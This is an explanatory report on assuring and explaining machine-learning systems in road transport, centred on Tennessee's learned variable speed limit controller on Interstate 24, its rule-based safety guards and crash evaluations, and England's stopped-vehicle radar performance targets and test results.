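# Assurance and Explanation Requirements for Machine Learning in Road and Transport Infrastructure

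## How roads use machine learning and who answers for it

In machine learning, software finds patterns in example data and applies them to new cases, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Road authorities, the public bodies that own or run road networks (such as National Highways in England or a US state transportation department), use it to time traffic signals, set speed limits, find stopped cars, catch offending drivers and forecast traffic. Vehicle makers and technology companies use it to drive vehicles. These systems affect people who never chose to deal with them, so their owners are expected to provide both assurance and explanation. Assurance means showing, before a system runs, that it is good enough for the job. Explanation means telling the people concerned how the system works or why it produced a result. Engineers and lawyers developed their methods for both mostly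 for equipment that follows fixed rules, and those methods suit machine learning poorly in some respects.

### What the systems do

Some systems control traffic. Researchers at the University of Toronto built a signal controller that uses camera data to set the lights at complex intersections in real time. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Teolis, Wallis and Chan report in *Artificial Intelligence and Transportation in Canada* (2026), a discussion paper for the Transportation Association of Canada, that the controller cut average vehicle delay by 30%. Variable speed limits can use a model that forecasts when dense traffic is about to break down, so that signs upstream show a lower limit before it does.

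Other systems detect events on the road. *AI Applications for Transportation Operations and Asset Management* (2026), a guide from ITS America, a US transport technology association, includes the use of cameras and sensors by transportation departments in Florida, Texas and Arizona to spot vehicles going the wrong way on a highway. Detecting a stopped car in a live lane or a traffic offence is a similar task. The Toronto Transit Commission, for example, has awarded a pilot contract for cameras that catch motorists who fail to stop for a streetcar with its doors open.

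Washington State is testing a model that predicts truck parking availability along the I-5 highway up to four hours ahead, according to *Transforming Transportation* (2026) by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering.

An automated driving system is hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task within set conditions, called its operational design domain. In a 2025 pilot in Toronto, driverless three-wheelers delivered small packages. Their operational design domain consisted mostly of a 32 km/h speed cap, a restriction to roads with a limit of 40 km/h or less, and a ban on left turns at intersections.

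Lastly, connected vehicles exchange radio messages with each other and with roadside equipment, for example to warn that a car ahead has braked hard or that a lane is closed. Teolis and colleagues expect learned models to sort these messages by type and urgency and to pick out the ones that look malicious.

Some of these systems act directly, while others only make recommendations. The National Academies use the term "decision-support tool" only for software that recommends an action and leaves a human to take it. The truck-parking forecast fits, as does a Texas tool that suggests when to close lanes for construction. The Toronto signal controller and the delivery vehicles act directly, and a message filter would too, since nobody could review each message it dropped. Wrong-way detection does both, because it alerts staff in the traffic management centre (the control room for monitoring the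 network) and switches on warning signs. Whether a speed-limit model acts directly depends on whether the authority connects it to the sign or to an operator's screen. For offence cameras, it depends on whether a person looks at the picture before a penalty goes out.

The National Academies warn that machine learning errors can have serious consequences even when a human must act on the output. An operator who has accepted two hundred sound recommendations will probably accept the next one without much thought.

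### How far adoption has gone

The World Road Association (PIARC), a body of national governments, commissioned an Irish engineering firm to find out how its members use AI. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence in the Road Sector* by Corbally, Kakouris and colleagues, draws on 148 sources, an international survey and eight interviews with eleven people. In high-income countries, 80% of respondents had clear plans to adopt AI by 2030, compared with 10% in upper-middle-income and low-income countries, though no respondent ruled it out. Road operations, traffic management and incident detection made up 48% of the uses reported by high-income countries, inspection 24% and drone-based sensing 14%. Poorer countries mostly had pilots or basic tools such as vehicle counting.

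The gap between rich and poor countries is believable, but the exact figures deserve less weight. The firm, Roughan & O'Donovan, says it reached 70 people for an association with 128 member countries, so a percentage for one income group may rest on a handful of answers. People who respond to a survey about AI are also probably more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues. The shares count reported applications, not roads or decisions, and the study excluded automated vehicles.

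The obstacles also differed. Respondents in richer countries worried about privacy and cybersecurity, while those in the poorest lacked skilled staff. Authorities everywhere found that the outputs did not fit their existing procedures. Road administrations in rich countries are advised to develop methods for assessing the risk of biased data, missing data and wrong outputs. If the countries furthest ahead still need that advice, some of them have presumably started using systems without such methods.

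### Why a learned model is harder to approve

Teolis and colleagues illustrate the difference between written rules and machine learning with two imaginary programs that recommend how to travel. System A follows written rules, such as recommending walking if the weather is sunny and the trip is under a kilometre. System B trains on records of travellers' choices and predicts the best mode for any distance and weather. An inspector can read System A's rules line by line, but System B has no such list, so the inspector has to look at the records. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee likewise explains that an ordinary component has a written functional specification, whereas the specification of a learned one is a set of training examples.

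So a model can give wrong results because of its training data even when its code is correct. Teolis and colleagues imagine a bridge manager who downloads a free maintenance model and enters her local climate and traffic. It predicts a far longer life for her bridges than she expected, because its makers trained it on data from a place with warmer weather and smaller vehicles.

Errors are also more common where examples are scarce, because training optimizes a model's average performance, which rare events barely affect. The National Academies committee, writing at the end of 2024, compared the best image classifier's accuracy on a standard benchmark, 97%, with an error rate of one in a billion, which it called a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is thirty million times higher. The comparison is a bit unfair to road equipment, though 97% accuracy would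 be poor for a traffic light too. Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 (least critical) to 4, and the committee's study suggests level 1 for traffic lights at an intersection and level 4 for an airliner's flight controls.

The committee proposes designing the whole system to tolerate a component that makes errors. Engineers can add radar that still works when the camera fails, or have the model estimate its uncertainty and switch to a simpler method when that is high. They can also add a safety guard, a fixed rule that overrides the model's output when it breaks a limit. Detecting unfamiliar conditions is harder. A detector works only if the training data already vary in the ways that new conditions will, and nobody can fully check that before the system goes into use.

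Roads and traffic change, so ITS America advises agencies to keep updating, retraining and revalidating their models. A reviewer can check a one-line edit to a fixed rule, but retraining can change a model's response to any input, including those the authority has already tested. An approval therefore covers only one version of the model, and the authority needs a way to decide which changes require a new review.

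Some machine-learning models are easy to interpret. Planners have used regression, which fits a formula to data, for decades, and the formula shows how much each factor counts. A single decision tree is also easy to follow step by step, but a neural network or a "random forest", which combines many trees, is not. Teolis and colleagues note that transport planners prefer to avoid "black box" models for this reason. A simpler model is easier to explain, but it can still be trained on data from unrepresentative bridges.

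### An assurance case for one sign

The evidence is usually organised as an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is safe enough. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), an assurance case has a main claim that is either true or false, smaller claims that support it, evidence for those smaller claims, and an argument for why the evidence is enough.

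Suppose a road authority wants a motorway sign that uses machine learning to warn drivers of queues. A model processes footage from roadside cameras and turns on the "queue ahead" message without an operator. The following very small example uses invented numbers.

- **Claim:** the sign is safe enough to run without an operator's confirmation on this three-kilometre stretch, day and night, in all weathers.
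- **Sub-claim 1:** the sign lights promptly when a queue forms, and rarely otherwise. *Evidence:* engineers replayed a year of recordings containing 400 queues. The sign lit within twenty seconds for all 400, and lit falsely twice.
- **Sub-claim 2:** if the cameras or the model fail, staff find out and take over. *Evidence:* in 50 tests engineers cut or corrupted the camera feed, and each time a safety guard alerted the traffic management centre within a minute.
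- **Doubt:** only six of the 400 queues formed in thick fog.

The argument joining these is that the sign can endanger drivers either by giving the wrong message while it works or by breaking down unnoticed. Each of the two sub-claims addresses one of those dangers.

If the sign misses queues at a true rate *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent queues is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect record cannot rule out with 95% confidence. This rate is about 0.75% for 400 queues and about 39% for the six in fog. The evidence is therefore quite good for the road as a whole but very weak for fog, when drivers most need the sign.

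Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. This one is an undercutting defeater because it shows that the evidence does not support "all weathers", without showing that the sign fails in fog. A recording of the sign missing a queue in fog would be a rebutting defeater, which is evidence against the claim itself. The authority could gather more fog recordings, add radar, or narrow the claim to clear conditions and have staff run the sign in fog. The last option is cheap, and a sensible reviewer would probably ask for it.

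Real cases are much bigger. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents, according to Yu and colleagues. The developer normally prepares and reviews the case, and a certification authority then accepts or rejects it. The authority's reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers, and with a document that long they may check the presentation more than the reasoning. The approach is spreading to road vehicles, since a UN regulation on automated driving now relies on a safety case.

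### Four audiences for an explanation

An assurance case is written mainly for the body that must give approval, but other people want information about the sign at other times. An explanation duty is a legal or contractual requirement to tell a named audience how a system works or why it produced an output. Agencies tend not to name the audience. *IEEE P7001*, an account of a draft transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE, lists five: users, the public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The draft sets testable levels of transparency for each group. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that IEEE has since ratified the standard. For roads, four audiences are enough, because lawyers and expert witnesses mostly want the same information as investigators.

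| Audience | When they ask | What they ask about the queue sign | What would answer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the control room | Within seconds | Should I override it? | The camera view that set it off, and how sure the model is |
| Approving authority | Before it runs, and after retraining | Does it work across the whole stretch and in all conditions? | The assurance case, including test results by weather and time of day |
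| Affected person | Days or weeks later | Why did this happen to me, and how do I contest it? | The facts of the one case, in plain words, and a person who can change the result |
| Investigator | After a crash or near miss | What did the system do, and why? | Time-stamped inputs and outputs, and the exact model version |

Information about a model that satisfies one audience can be useless to another. Test results broken down by weather won't help an operator who has ten seconds to decide, and a list of model weights won't help a driver contest a fine. Operators need explanations for practical reasons. ITS America finds that staff hesitate to trust automated decisions when they cannot see how a model reached them, and it sees no consistent method yet for interpreting models. For people affected by a decision, the concern is fairness. The National Academies describe a hypothetical AI agent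 that searches public records, traffic cameras and social media and suspends driving licences by itself. A wrong decision could lose somebody their job.

The investigator is the easiest to forget, because nobody needs the logs until something goes wrong. An incident review is an inquiry by the operator, a regulator or an independent investigator into a failure or near miss. If the authority has retrained the model since a crash and kept no copy of the old version, investigators can't rerun the model that was in use at the time.

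### Who governs what

Road authorities buy the signs, signals and cameras on their roads, decide when to switch them on, and run the control rooms. An authority may therefore both write and accept the case for a speed limit set by machine learning, without the outside certifier that Yu and colleagues describe. Its influence over the supplier comes largely from the contract, so if the contract doesn't require test data and logs, the authority may have little to give any of the four audiences.

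Vehicle regulators govern the vehicles that manufacturers sell. In Great Britain they work mainly through type approval, in which a regulator approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells it in volume. The government's *Road Safety Strategy* includes a consultation on requiring 18 new safety technologies through type approval. When a car receives a speed limit by radio from a roadside unit, both kinds of body are involved, one responsible for the unit and the other for the car.

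Standards bodies write the technical rules but do not approve the systems used on roads. IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electronic systems in general, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. ISO 21448 may matter most for learned components because it covers harm that occurs without a fault, when a system encounters a situation it cannot handle, as the queue sign might in fog. A standard binds an agency or manufacturer only when a law, regulator or contract requires it.

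General AI law is patchy. The EU's AI Act classifies some traffic-control systems as high-risk. Canada has no federal AI statute. The government's bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in early 2025, and Teolis and colleagues saw no timetable for another. Canada does have a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, but it is of little use to the owner of a signal controller.

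Accident investigation is the weakest part of the oversight of machine learning on roads, at least in Great Britain. The Johnson government announced a road investigation branch in *Government launches country's first ever investigation branch focused on road safety*. In January 2024 a minister wrote that the department would not create one for now, though its Automated Vehicles Bill included powers to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles (*Letter from Minister for Roads and Local Transport*, 2024, published by the Victims' Commissioner). The *Road Safety Strategy* of January 2026 revived the plan, but on 8 June 2026 the minister Lilian Greenwood told Parliament that the branch's operating model was still undecided (*Road Safety Investigation Branch*, 2026, carried by Parallel Parliament). Investigation powers have therefore been written for crashes involving driverless cars,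 but a crash under a speed limit chosen using machine learning would, for now, probably fall to the police and the authority that set the limit.

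## Learned speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee

Tennessee uses a learned model to set a legal speed limit. Since 8 March 2024, the model has controlled the overhead signs on 17 miles of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, a stretch that carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. This is the most congested highway in the state and has one of its highest crash rates, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), which reports on a $2.6 million federal grant. Extra lanes would have cost billions of dollars, so the department installed signs, radar sensors and cameras instead.

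Vanderbilt University in Nashville developed the model. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first controller of its kind on a real highway. In its first six months it made about 35 million decisions, which affected 28 million trips.

### How a sign picks its number

There are 67 signs about half a mile apart, 34 westbound towards Nashville and 33 eastbound. Every 30 seconds, software sets each one to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, the same for all lanes. It chooses the limit using the speed and occupancy of the traffic at a radar sensor just past the sign, the speed and occupancy at the next sign upstream, and the limit it has just chosen for the next sign downstream. Occupancy is the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor.

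The training method is called "multi-agent" because it treats each sign as a separate agent, but all 67 signs use the same trained neural network. In effect there is one policy (a rule for turning inputs into actions), which the software applies to each sign every half minute. It starts with the sign furthest downstream and works against the flow of traffic, so each choice can take account of the choice made for the sign ahead.

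The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. The reward for one sign at one moment is

*r* = *w*ₐ*r*ₐ + *w*ₛ*r*ₛ + *w*ₘ*r*ₘ

The adaptability term *r*ₐ penalises a high limit over congested traffic. The safety term *r*ₛ rewards signs that step the limit down smoothly before the tail of a queue. The mobility term *r*ₘ rewards a high limit when traffic allows one. The safety and mobility terms conflict upstream of a queue, so choosing the weights *w* means judging how much speed to give up for a gentler approach. Zhang and colleagues give the weights in an earlier paper on the training method, but don't report whether anyone at the department reviewed them.

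### Training in a simulator

The department had wanted to develop the system from field data, but supply-chain problems delayed the signs and sensors until June 2023. The team therefore trained the system in a traffic simulator.

The researchers trained the network on a seven-mile, four-lane model of Interstate 24 with eight speed-limit signs upstream of a busy on-ramp. In the first simulated hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the main road, enough to form a queue at the ramp. In the second hour, the inflow halved and the queue cleared. The researchers assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although each driver who obeys also slows those behind. They then tested the network on a 17-mile model with 34 signs, in three scenarios with several bottlenecks and different levels of compliance.

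*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared sensor readings from ten simulated runs with those from ten real rush hours, using a standard measure of the distance between two datasets. The real days differed from one another, and differed even more from the simulations. The paper nevertheless describes the network as robust because the safety guards seldom had to correct it. That shows that its outputs kept to the rules in unfamiliar traffic, but not that they were good. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) advises agencies to get sensors and data working before building the model.

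### The fixed rules around the network

Each speed limit the learned system chooses must pass four fixed rules before drivers see it. The rules come from the Tennessee Department of Transportation and the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the federal standard for road signs.

The manual allows a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring signs that lead drivers into slower traffic. A sequence of 70, 60, 50 complies, but 70, 50, 30 does not. The software therefore masks, or removes, any speed that would break this rule before the network selects one. If the next sign downstream is set to 40, this sign can show only 30, 40 or 50. The rule does not apply where traffic speeds up.

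This rule provides much of the warning by itself. If a sign inside a queue shows 30 mph, the three signs before it can show at most 60, 50 and 40 mph, in the order drivers reach them, whatever the network has learned about those three signs. A simple program that recognised queues and otherwise chose the highest permitted limit would produce the same sequence.

The speed matching guard is meant to keep the posted limit near the actual speed of traffic. It acts only when the network picks 30 or 70 mph, where large gaps are most likely. If the network picks 30 while traffic is moving at 47 mph, the guard rounds 47 up to 50 and posts that, unless the downstream sign is so low that 50 would break the 10 mph rule. If the downstream sign shows 30, for example, the guard posts 40. If the network picks 70 over dense traffic moving at 33 mph, the guard posts 40 instead.

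The maximum speed limit is 70 mph on most of the road and 65 or 55 on some segments, and staff in the traffic management center can set a lower maximum for roadworks. The sign shows the lower of the network's output and the segment maximum, so if the network outputs 70 in a 55 zone, the sign shows 55.

The department does not want any sign to show a higher limit than both its neighbours, so the software applies a bounce correction. If drivers would pass signs showing 30, 60 and 50, it lowers the middle sign to the higher of its two neighbours, which gives 30, 50, 50. The formula in the 2024 paper uses the lower neighbour instead, which would give 30, 30, 50. Either the rule changed or one of the papers has a misprint, and an outside reviewer would need to know which.

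The software applies masking before the segment maximum, and the published steps do not repeat the 10 mph check in between. Read literally, these steps could let a sign show 70 when staff have set a temporary maximum of 45 at the next one. The state's own traffic software checks every set of limits for violations before posting it, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain what drivers see when a set fails.

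These rules restrict the form of the limits but don't ensure that a warning appears. If the network chose 60 mph for traffic moving at 15 mph while the next sign showed 50, the published guards would allow it, because speed matching doesn't apply to choices of 40, 50 or 60. Preventing missed warnings, probably the most dangerous error, therefore depends on the network and the testing.

### Testing and release

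The network first ran in open loop, receiving live sensor data and producing speed limits that nobody posted. It ran this way from 1 January 2024 or earlier until 8 March, when it began controlling the signs. Open-loop running shows how a controller reacts to real traffic without putting anyone at risk, but it can't show how drivers react to the controller.

Every new version of the software now goes through the same stages. Developers debug it on live data, then run it in a separate test environment at Vanderbilt for about a month and monitor its behaviour. They then carry out user acceptance testing, connecting it to the state's traffic software and going through a checklist of expected responses. If it passes, the department deploys it on the road, and Vanderbilt keeps a mirror copy running to spot problems. By December 2024 the team had put 16 releases through this process, including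 new features, new data feeds and changes to the speed-limit algorithm.

Since every version goes through the same process, nobody has to decide which changes need a fresh review. The weak point is the pass mark, because Zhang and colleagues describe the acceptance checklist as a test of compatibility and mention no limit on the rate of missed warnings above which a release would be blocked. Neither they nor the department presents the evidence as an assurance case. EU law might class a controller like this as high-risk, but in Tennessee the department decides what evidence is enough.

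The published accounts also disagree about whether the model changes between releases. The Tennessee Department of Transportation writes that the system "is now learning from real-world scenarios and data inputs". The researchers describe a network that learned in simulation and is adjusted through releases. Their account is more detailed and more likely to be correct. If the department were right, a month of testing would cover only the model as it stood on the day of release.

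### What the "98%" measures

According to the researchers' abstract, the learned policy operated "up to 98% of the time", and safety guards overrode it the rest of the time. The figure comes from 34 million decisions between March and September 2024 and excludes signs with a lower maximum limit.

| Share of decisions that no guard changed | All signs | Only signs with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
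| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Leaving those signs out is defensible because the corrections to them are trivial. The network has no input for the local maximum speed limit, so in light traffic it picks 70 mph in a 55 mph zone, and the guard corrects it every 30 seconds all night.

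Light traffic also inflates the 98%, because for most of the day the right limit is 70 mph and the guards have nothing to correct. A controller that always picked 70 would go uncorrected all night too. In the eastbound peak, when the choice is hard, the guards changed 13.5% of decisions, mostly through speed matching. That is roughly 450 changes an hour in one direction. The guards are therefore a working part of the controller, and copying the network to another road without them would mean installing a different system.

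The figure also counts a decision as the network's own when masking stopped the network from picking an illegal step, so the fixed rules shaped a larger share of decisions than the table shows. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

A more useful test used I-24 MOTION, a set of 276 cameras that track individual vehicles along 4.2 miles of the same road. The researchers searched data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 for places where traffic between two signs fell below 30 mph. The sign just before such a place should have shown 30 as the driver passed it. Under the learned controller, it did so 88.6% of the time. Under the state's previous rule-based program, which ran in the background on the same radar data, it would have done so 74.4% of the time. Only 1.6% of the learned controller's warnings were false, compared with 1.7% for the rule-based program.

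The learned controller missed 11.4% of warnings, compared with 25.6% for the old one, but the test covered only seven signs on June mornings. When the researchers scored the learned controller with its own radar data instead of the cameras, its success rate was 98.0%. A road authority that checks a controller only against the sensors that feed it will probably overestimate how well it performs.

After a crash or other unexpected slowdown, the controller lowered the limits in under a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old program. The traffic management center's incident records began more than nine minutes after the slowdown.

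### Whether crashes fell

Three evaluations cover crashes. The Vanderbilt team assessed its own controller. Stantec, the engineering firm that managed the grant project, also led the evaluation for the department. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) comes from a separate team at the University of Tennessee, though the department paid for the study.

| Evaluation | What it compares | Result |
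|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Year before and year after the signs went live on 20 June 2023, signs active | 18.4 to 15.8 crashes a month (−14%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same years, signs inactive | 23.6 to 26.5 crashes a month (+12%) |
| Tennessee Department of Transportation | January 2021 to June 2023 against June 2023 to December 2024 | 1,811 to 1,679 primary crashes a year (−7%) |
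| Gu and Han | Actual crashes against a prediction for the same road without the signs | 1,130 rear-end crashes against 1,314 predicted (−14%) |

The abstract also reports a 26% fall in the crash rate, which the results section does not derive. The figure equals the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise, and may have been calculated that way on the assumption that crashes with the signs active would otherwise also have risen by 12%. Percentages of different totals cannot be added like this, and the proper calculation on the same assumption gives a fall of about 24%.

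"Active" means that the nearest sign was showing less than its maximum. No signs existed in the earlier year, so the researchers ran that year's radar data through the algorithm to work out when signs would have been active. The two categories together had 42.0 crashes a month before and 42.3 after. The total did not fall, so the case for a benefit depends on whether crashes would otherwise have risen. There is some evidence that they would have. Traffic on the road grew by 6.6%, and over the same period crashes rose by about 19% on Interstate 65 south of Nashville and 9% on Interstate 40 to the east.

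The crash counts are also small. Over twelve months, crashes with the signs active fell from about 221 to 190. If crashes are independent events, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big roughly one time in eight. Secondary crashes, which happen in the disruption after an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 a month to 3.6, and that drop is harder to attribute to chance.

Neither result measures the effect of the learned model alone, because it ran the signs for only the last 15 weeks of the year after they went live. Other software ran them before that. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI system with a 14% reduction in crashes on the corridor but leaves out the 12% rise with the signs inactive.

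The state's report does separate the phases, comparing each with the same months in earlier years. Primary crashes fell by 18% in the summer of 2023, when the new signs were on but the AI system was not yet in use. They fell by 1% while that system followed fixed rules, and by 16% once the learned model took over. The fall was therefore larger under the learned model than under fixed rules, but no larger than with the signs alone. The phases also cover different seasons, and the baseline includes 2021, when traffic was unusually light and drivers lost less than half as many hours to delay as in 2022.

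Crash costs rose by 14%, or $32 million, in the learned phase. The department attributes this to an increase in serious-injury crashes from 27 to 30, but the cost estimate does not fit the crash counts published with it. The department values each serious-injury crash at $1.25 million, so three more would add less than $4 million. Fatal crashes, valued at $13.2 million each, fell from nine to eight.

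Two further problems affect every before-and-after crash count on this road. First, many crashes are never recorded. Over about five months, 36% of the crashes the MOTION cameras picked up were in neither the traffic management center's database nor the police-based one. The new signs helped staff notice more crashes, which would make the "after" period look worse than it was. Second, much else changed on the road, including lane-closure signals, better radar and traffic volume.

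The department chose not to switch the system off for a comparison because it did not want to deprive the public of the benefits. That is a fair reason to keep the signs on, but it doesn't explain why nobody alternated the two controllers, say week by week. Drivers would have had variable limits throughout, and the old program was already running in the background.

Gu and Han account for the outside changes better than the other two evaluations do. They used other interstates around Nashville as comparison roads and a statistical model to predict how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the signs. Besides the 14% fall in rear-end crashes, they found a 10.4% fall in minor-injury crashes and a 3.8% fall in crashes with only property damage. The larger fall in rear-end crashes makes sense because queue warnings ought to prevent them.

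The evaluation is limited because it covered the signs and lane signals together. The evaluators state that they did not assess the AI system, to which they had limited access, and they date the AI system's deployment to late summer 2025, more than a year after the learned model took over the signs. They also complain that outside consultants hold much of the operational data, which makes impartial evaluation harder. After the signs went live, the median peak delay westbound rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile, though the road was also carrying more traffic.

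Gu and Han's estimate of value for money is less certain than it looks. They put the benefits at $1.13 for every dollar of cost, compared with $4.98 in the state's report. Much of the gap comes from fatal crashes. The state counted one avoided each year, worth $13.2 million of its $29.8 million in annual crash savings, while Gu and Han left out deaths because they judged the evidence too weak. But their table lists 34 serious-injury crashes against a prediction of 29.3 and reports an 18.1% reduction. The 34 may be a misprint, since a count of 24 would match that percentage. If 34 is right, the return drops to about 75 cents on the dollar.

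The signs have probably reduced rear-end crashes. The learned model gives better warnings than the program it replaced, and this plausibly prevents some crashes, but no published evaluation isolates that effect.

### What drivers and operators are told

The overhead signs show drivers a speed limit without a reason for it, and the department's main provision for explanation is the speed-matching rule. Zhang and colleagues say the rule exists so that limits can be "easily explained to motorists", even though it prevents "more exotic" designs for dissolving stop-and-go waves. The department may have given up a real benefit, since a Dutch controller based on the theory of such waves resolved nearly 80% of them when it was active. But because the signs roughly follow the speed of traffic, drivers can make sense of the limits without anyone having to interpret the neural network.

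That is probably enough for a warning but may not be enough for a fine. Gu and Han found that drivers in the fast lane often ignored the limits, especially in the morning rush into Nashville, and they recommend targeted policing or automated speed enforcement. A driver who contested a ticket would need to know what the sign showed at the time. The state could look this up, because the system logs the measured speed and the posted limit every 30 seconds. Fair enforcement would still have to allow for timing, because a car at 60 mph takes 30 seconds to reach the next sign, and the limit on the last sign may have changed by then.

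The department describes the whole system as decision support that makes suggestions to staff, which is accurate for diversion routes and signal timing but not for speed limits. The software posts speed limits without waiting for approval, and no operator could review 134 choices a minute. Staff see the current limits on a status screen, and several have found an unplanned use for it. When limits drop at an odd time or place, they point a camera there and often find a crash before anyone has phoned it in.

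There is little evidence of what operators think. The department reports that its staff were highly satisfied and that few suggestions were ignored or modified. The appendix to its report contains four interviews, but only one includes questions about the AI system. In that interview, a morning-shift operator rated the suggestions five out of five, but the questions concern the months up to 8 March 2024, when the system still followed fixed rules. The report therefore contains no operator's opinion of the learned model and no information on whether staff would recognise a bad speed limit.

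Investigators and outside researchers are better served, because the Vanderbilt team has published the algorithm and the recorded inputs and outputs from one morning rush hour. Anyone can rerun those decisions and check them. The team is still unclear about why the network chooses one limit over another, and suggests trying to understand its logic by training a simpler model to imitate it. Neither the team nor the department describes a procedure for reviewing a crash in which a sign showed the wrong limit.

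## Road agencies' rules for their own systems in England and the United States

Tennessee's transportation department tested its own controller and decided that the results were good enough. Some larger bodies have written general rules for such decisions. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main A-roads, has published requirements for machine learning, and the US government has rules for the AI that federal agencies use.

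### National Highways' machine-learning requirements

Highways England's requirements for using its information to build machine-learning models fill one short web page, *Data science*. Model builders must keep an ethics checklist for every stage of the work, along with approvals, release notes, defect reports, and statistics on each dataset with a comment on its suitability.

When they replace a model, they must also store the old version, record who authorised the change and when, assess its likely impact and work out how to reverse it. They must keep retired models for "a suitable period of time" so that staff can review past decisions. An investigator would need the same records after a crash.

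The page is weaker on accuracy, for which it sets no minimum. It says only that accuracy measures should take account of the "information lifecycle" of the data, which presumably means allowing for data that go out of date. Human review and explainability apply "where reasonable". Builders should also tune their models continuously, which is hard to reconcile with the change controls. If every adjustment needs a named approver, release notes and a roll-back analysis, a team will either tune its models rarely or approve changes carelessly.

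The rules cover models built with the company's information, so a supplier that trains a detector on its own data and sells it as a finished product may fall outside them. It is unclear whether the rules are still in force, because the page has no date and still uses the name Highways England, which the company dropped in 2021.

### Radar that detects stopped vehicles

On an all-lane-running motorway, the hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane, so a driver whose car breaks down between emergency areas may have to stop in live traffic. Between 2010 and 2012, the Highways Agency, a forerunner of National Highways, identified the risk from such breakdowns, especially outside peak hours. Trials on the M62 and M25 led to a system called stopped-vehicle detection.

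Radars beside the road track moving vehicles and raise an alert if one stops in a lane or an emergency area. Software automatically puts "report of obstruction" on the signs upstream. Meanwhile, an operator in the control room checks the cameras, closes the lane with a red X if necessary, and sends a traffic officer.

The system does not appear to use machine learning. *The ITS safety system for highways, tunnels, and bridges*, by its supplier, Navtech Radar, describes software that interprets the radar data using rules that engineers configure for each customer. The public reports on the system's performance in England mention no learned component. The case is still relevant because an outside body judged the detector by comparing its alerts with what had happened on the road, a method that works the same way whether the software follows written rules or learned ones.

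National Highways set its own performance targets for its stopped-vehicle detection system in a technical specification. The system must detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles, raise alerts within 20 seconds, and cover 95% of the lanes and emergency areas. Fewer than 15% of its alerts may be false. The Office of Rail and Road, which regulates Britain's railways and monitors National Highways, gives the reasons for these targets in its *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022). The company based them partly on what the technology could achieve at the time. It also balanced the targets against each other, because a higher detection rate would have meant slower alerts.

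In February 2022 the company estimated that a system meeting these targets would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8%. An assurance case needs an argument like this to connect test scores with safety. But the company did not work out whether a stricter target, such as 90% detection, would cut the risk further. It told the Office of Rail and Road it had considered this during the trials, but supplied no evidence of its conclusions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 80% is a good target or just one the company expected to meet.

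### What the tests showed

A parliamentary inquiry in 2021 criticised the safety of these motorways, and the Department for Transport asked the Office of Rail and Road to assess their safety systems. The regulator examined the company's results, challenged them and visited control rooms, but did not run its own tests. For each stretch of motorway, or "scheme", company staff review 24 hours of camera footage, note every vehicle that stops, and check whether the radar raised an alert and how quickly. They also check the alerts against the footage to find false ones.

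National Highways had installed the radar on every all-lane-running motorway by September 2022, six months early, so it had little chance to learn from the first sites. The table gives the national results. The last column is the detection rate multiplied by the share of detections made within 20 seconds.

| Year | Schemes tested | Stops detected (target: at least 80%) | False alerts (target: under 15%) | Average time to alert (target: 20 seconds or less) | Share of all stops detected within 20 seconds |
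|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 67.5% | 74.8% | 47.6 seconds | not comparable |
| 2023 | 21 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 seconds | 82% |
| 2024 | 12 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 seconds | 78% |
| 2025 | 25 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 seconds | 75% |

Navtech Radar (2021) had advertised an alert within ten seconds of a vehicle stopping. In the 2022 results, three in four alerts were false, and each false alert could warn drivers of an obstruction that did not exist. Operators classified fewer than 70% of alerts within 90 seconds, against a target of 95%. National Highways attributed part of the false-alert rate to the test, which counted an alert as false if the car soon drove off or was standing in a queue.

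The radars were already in use when these results came in, so the company was running a system that its own evidence showed was below specification. That was probably still the right choice, because a detector that finds two thirds of stopped cars is better than none, as long as operators don't start ignoring it because of false alerts. But the promised 51.8% cut in risk depended on performance the system had not reached.

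The regulator called for urgent action and warned that it could use its formal powers. National Highways committed to meeting the targets by the end of June 2023. It changed the software to improve the radar's performance and filter out repeated alerts from queues, tested the changes on parts of the M20, M1 and M6, and had extended them to the other schemes by 14 June.

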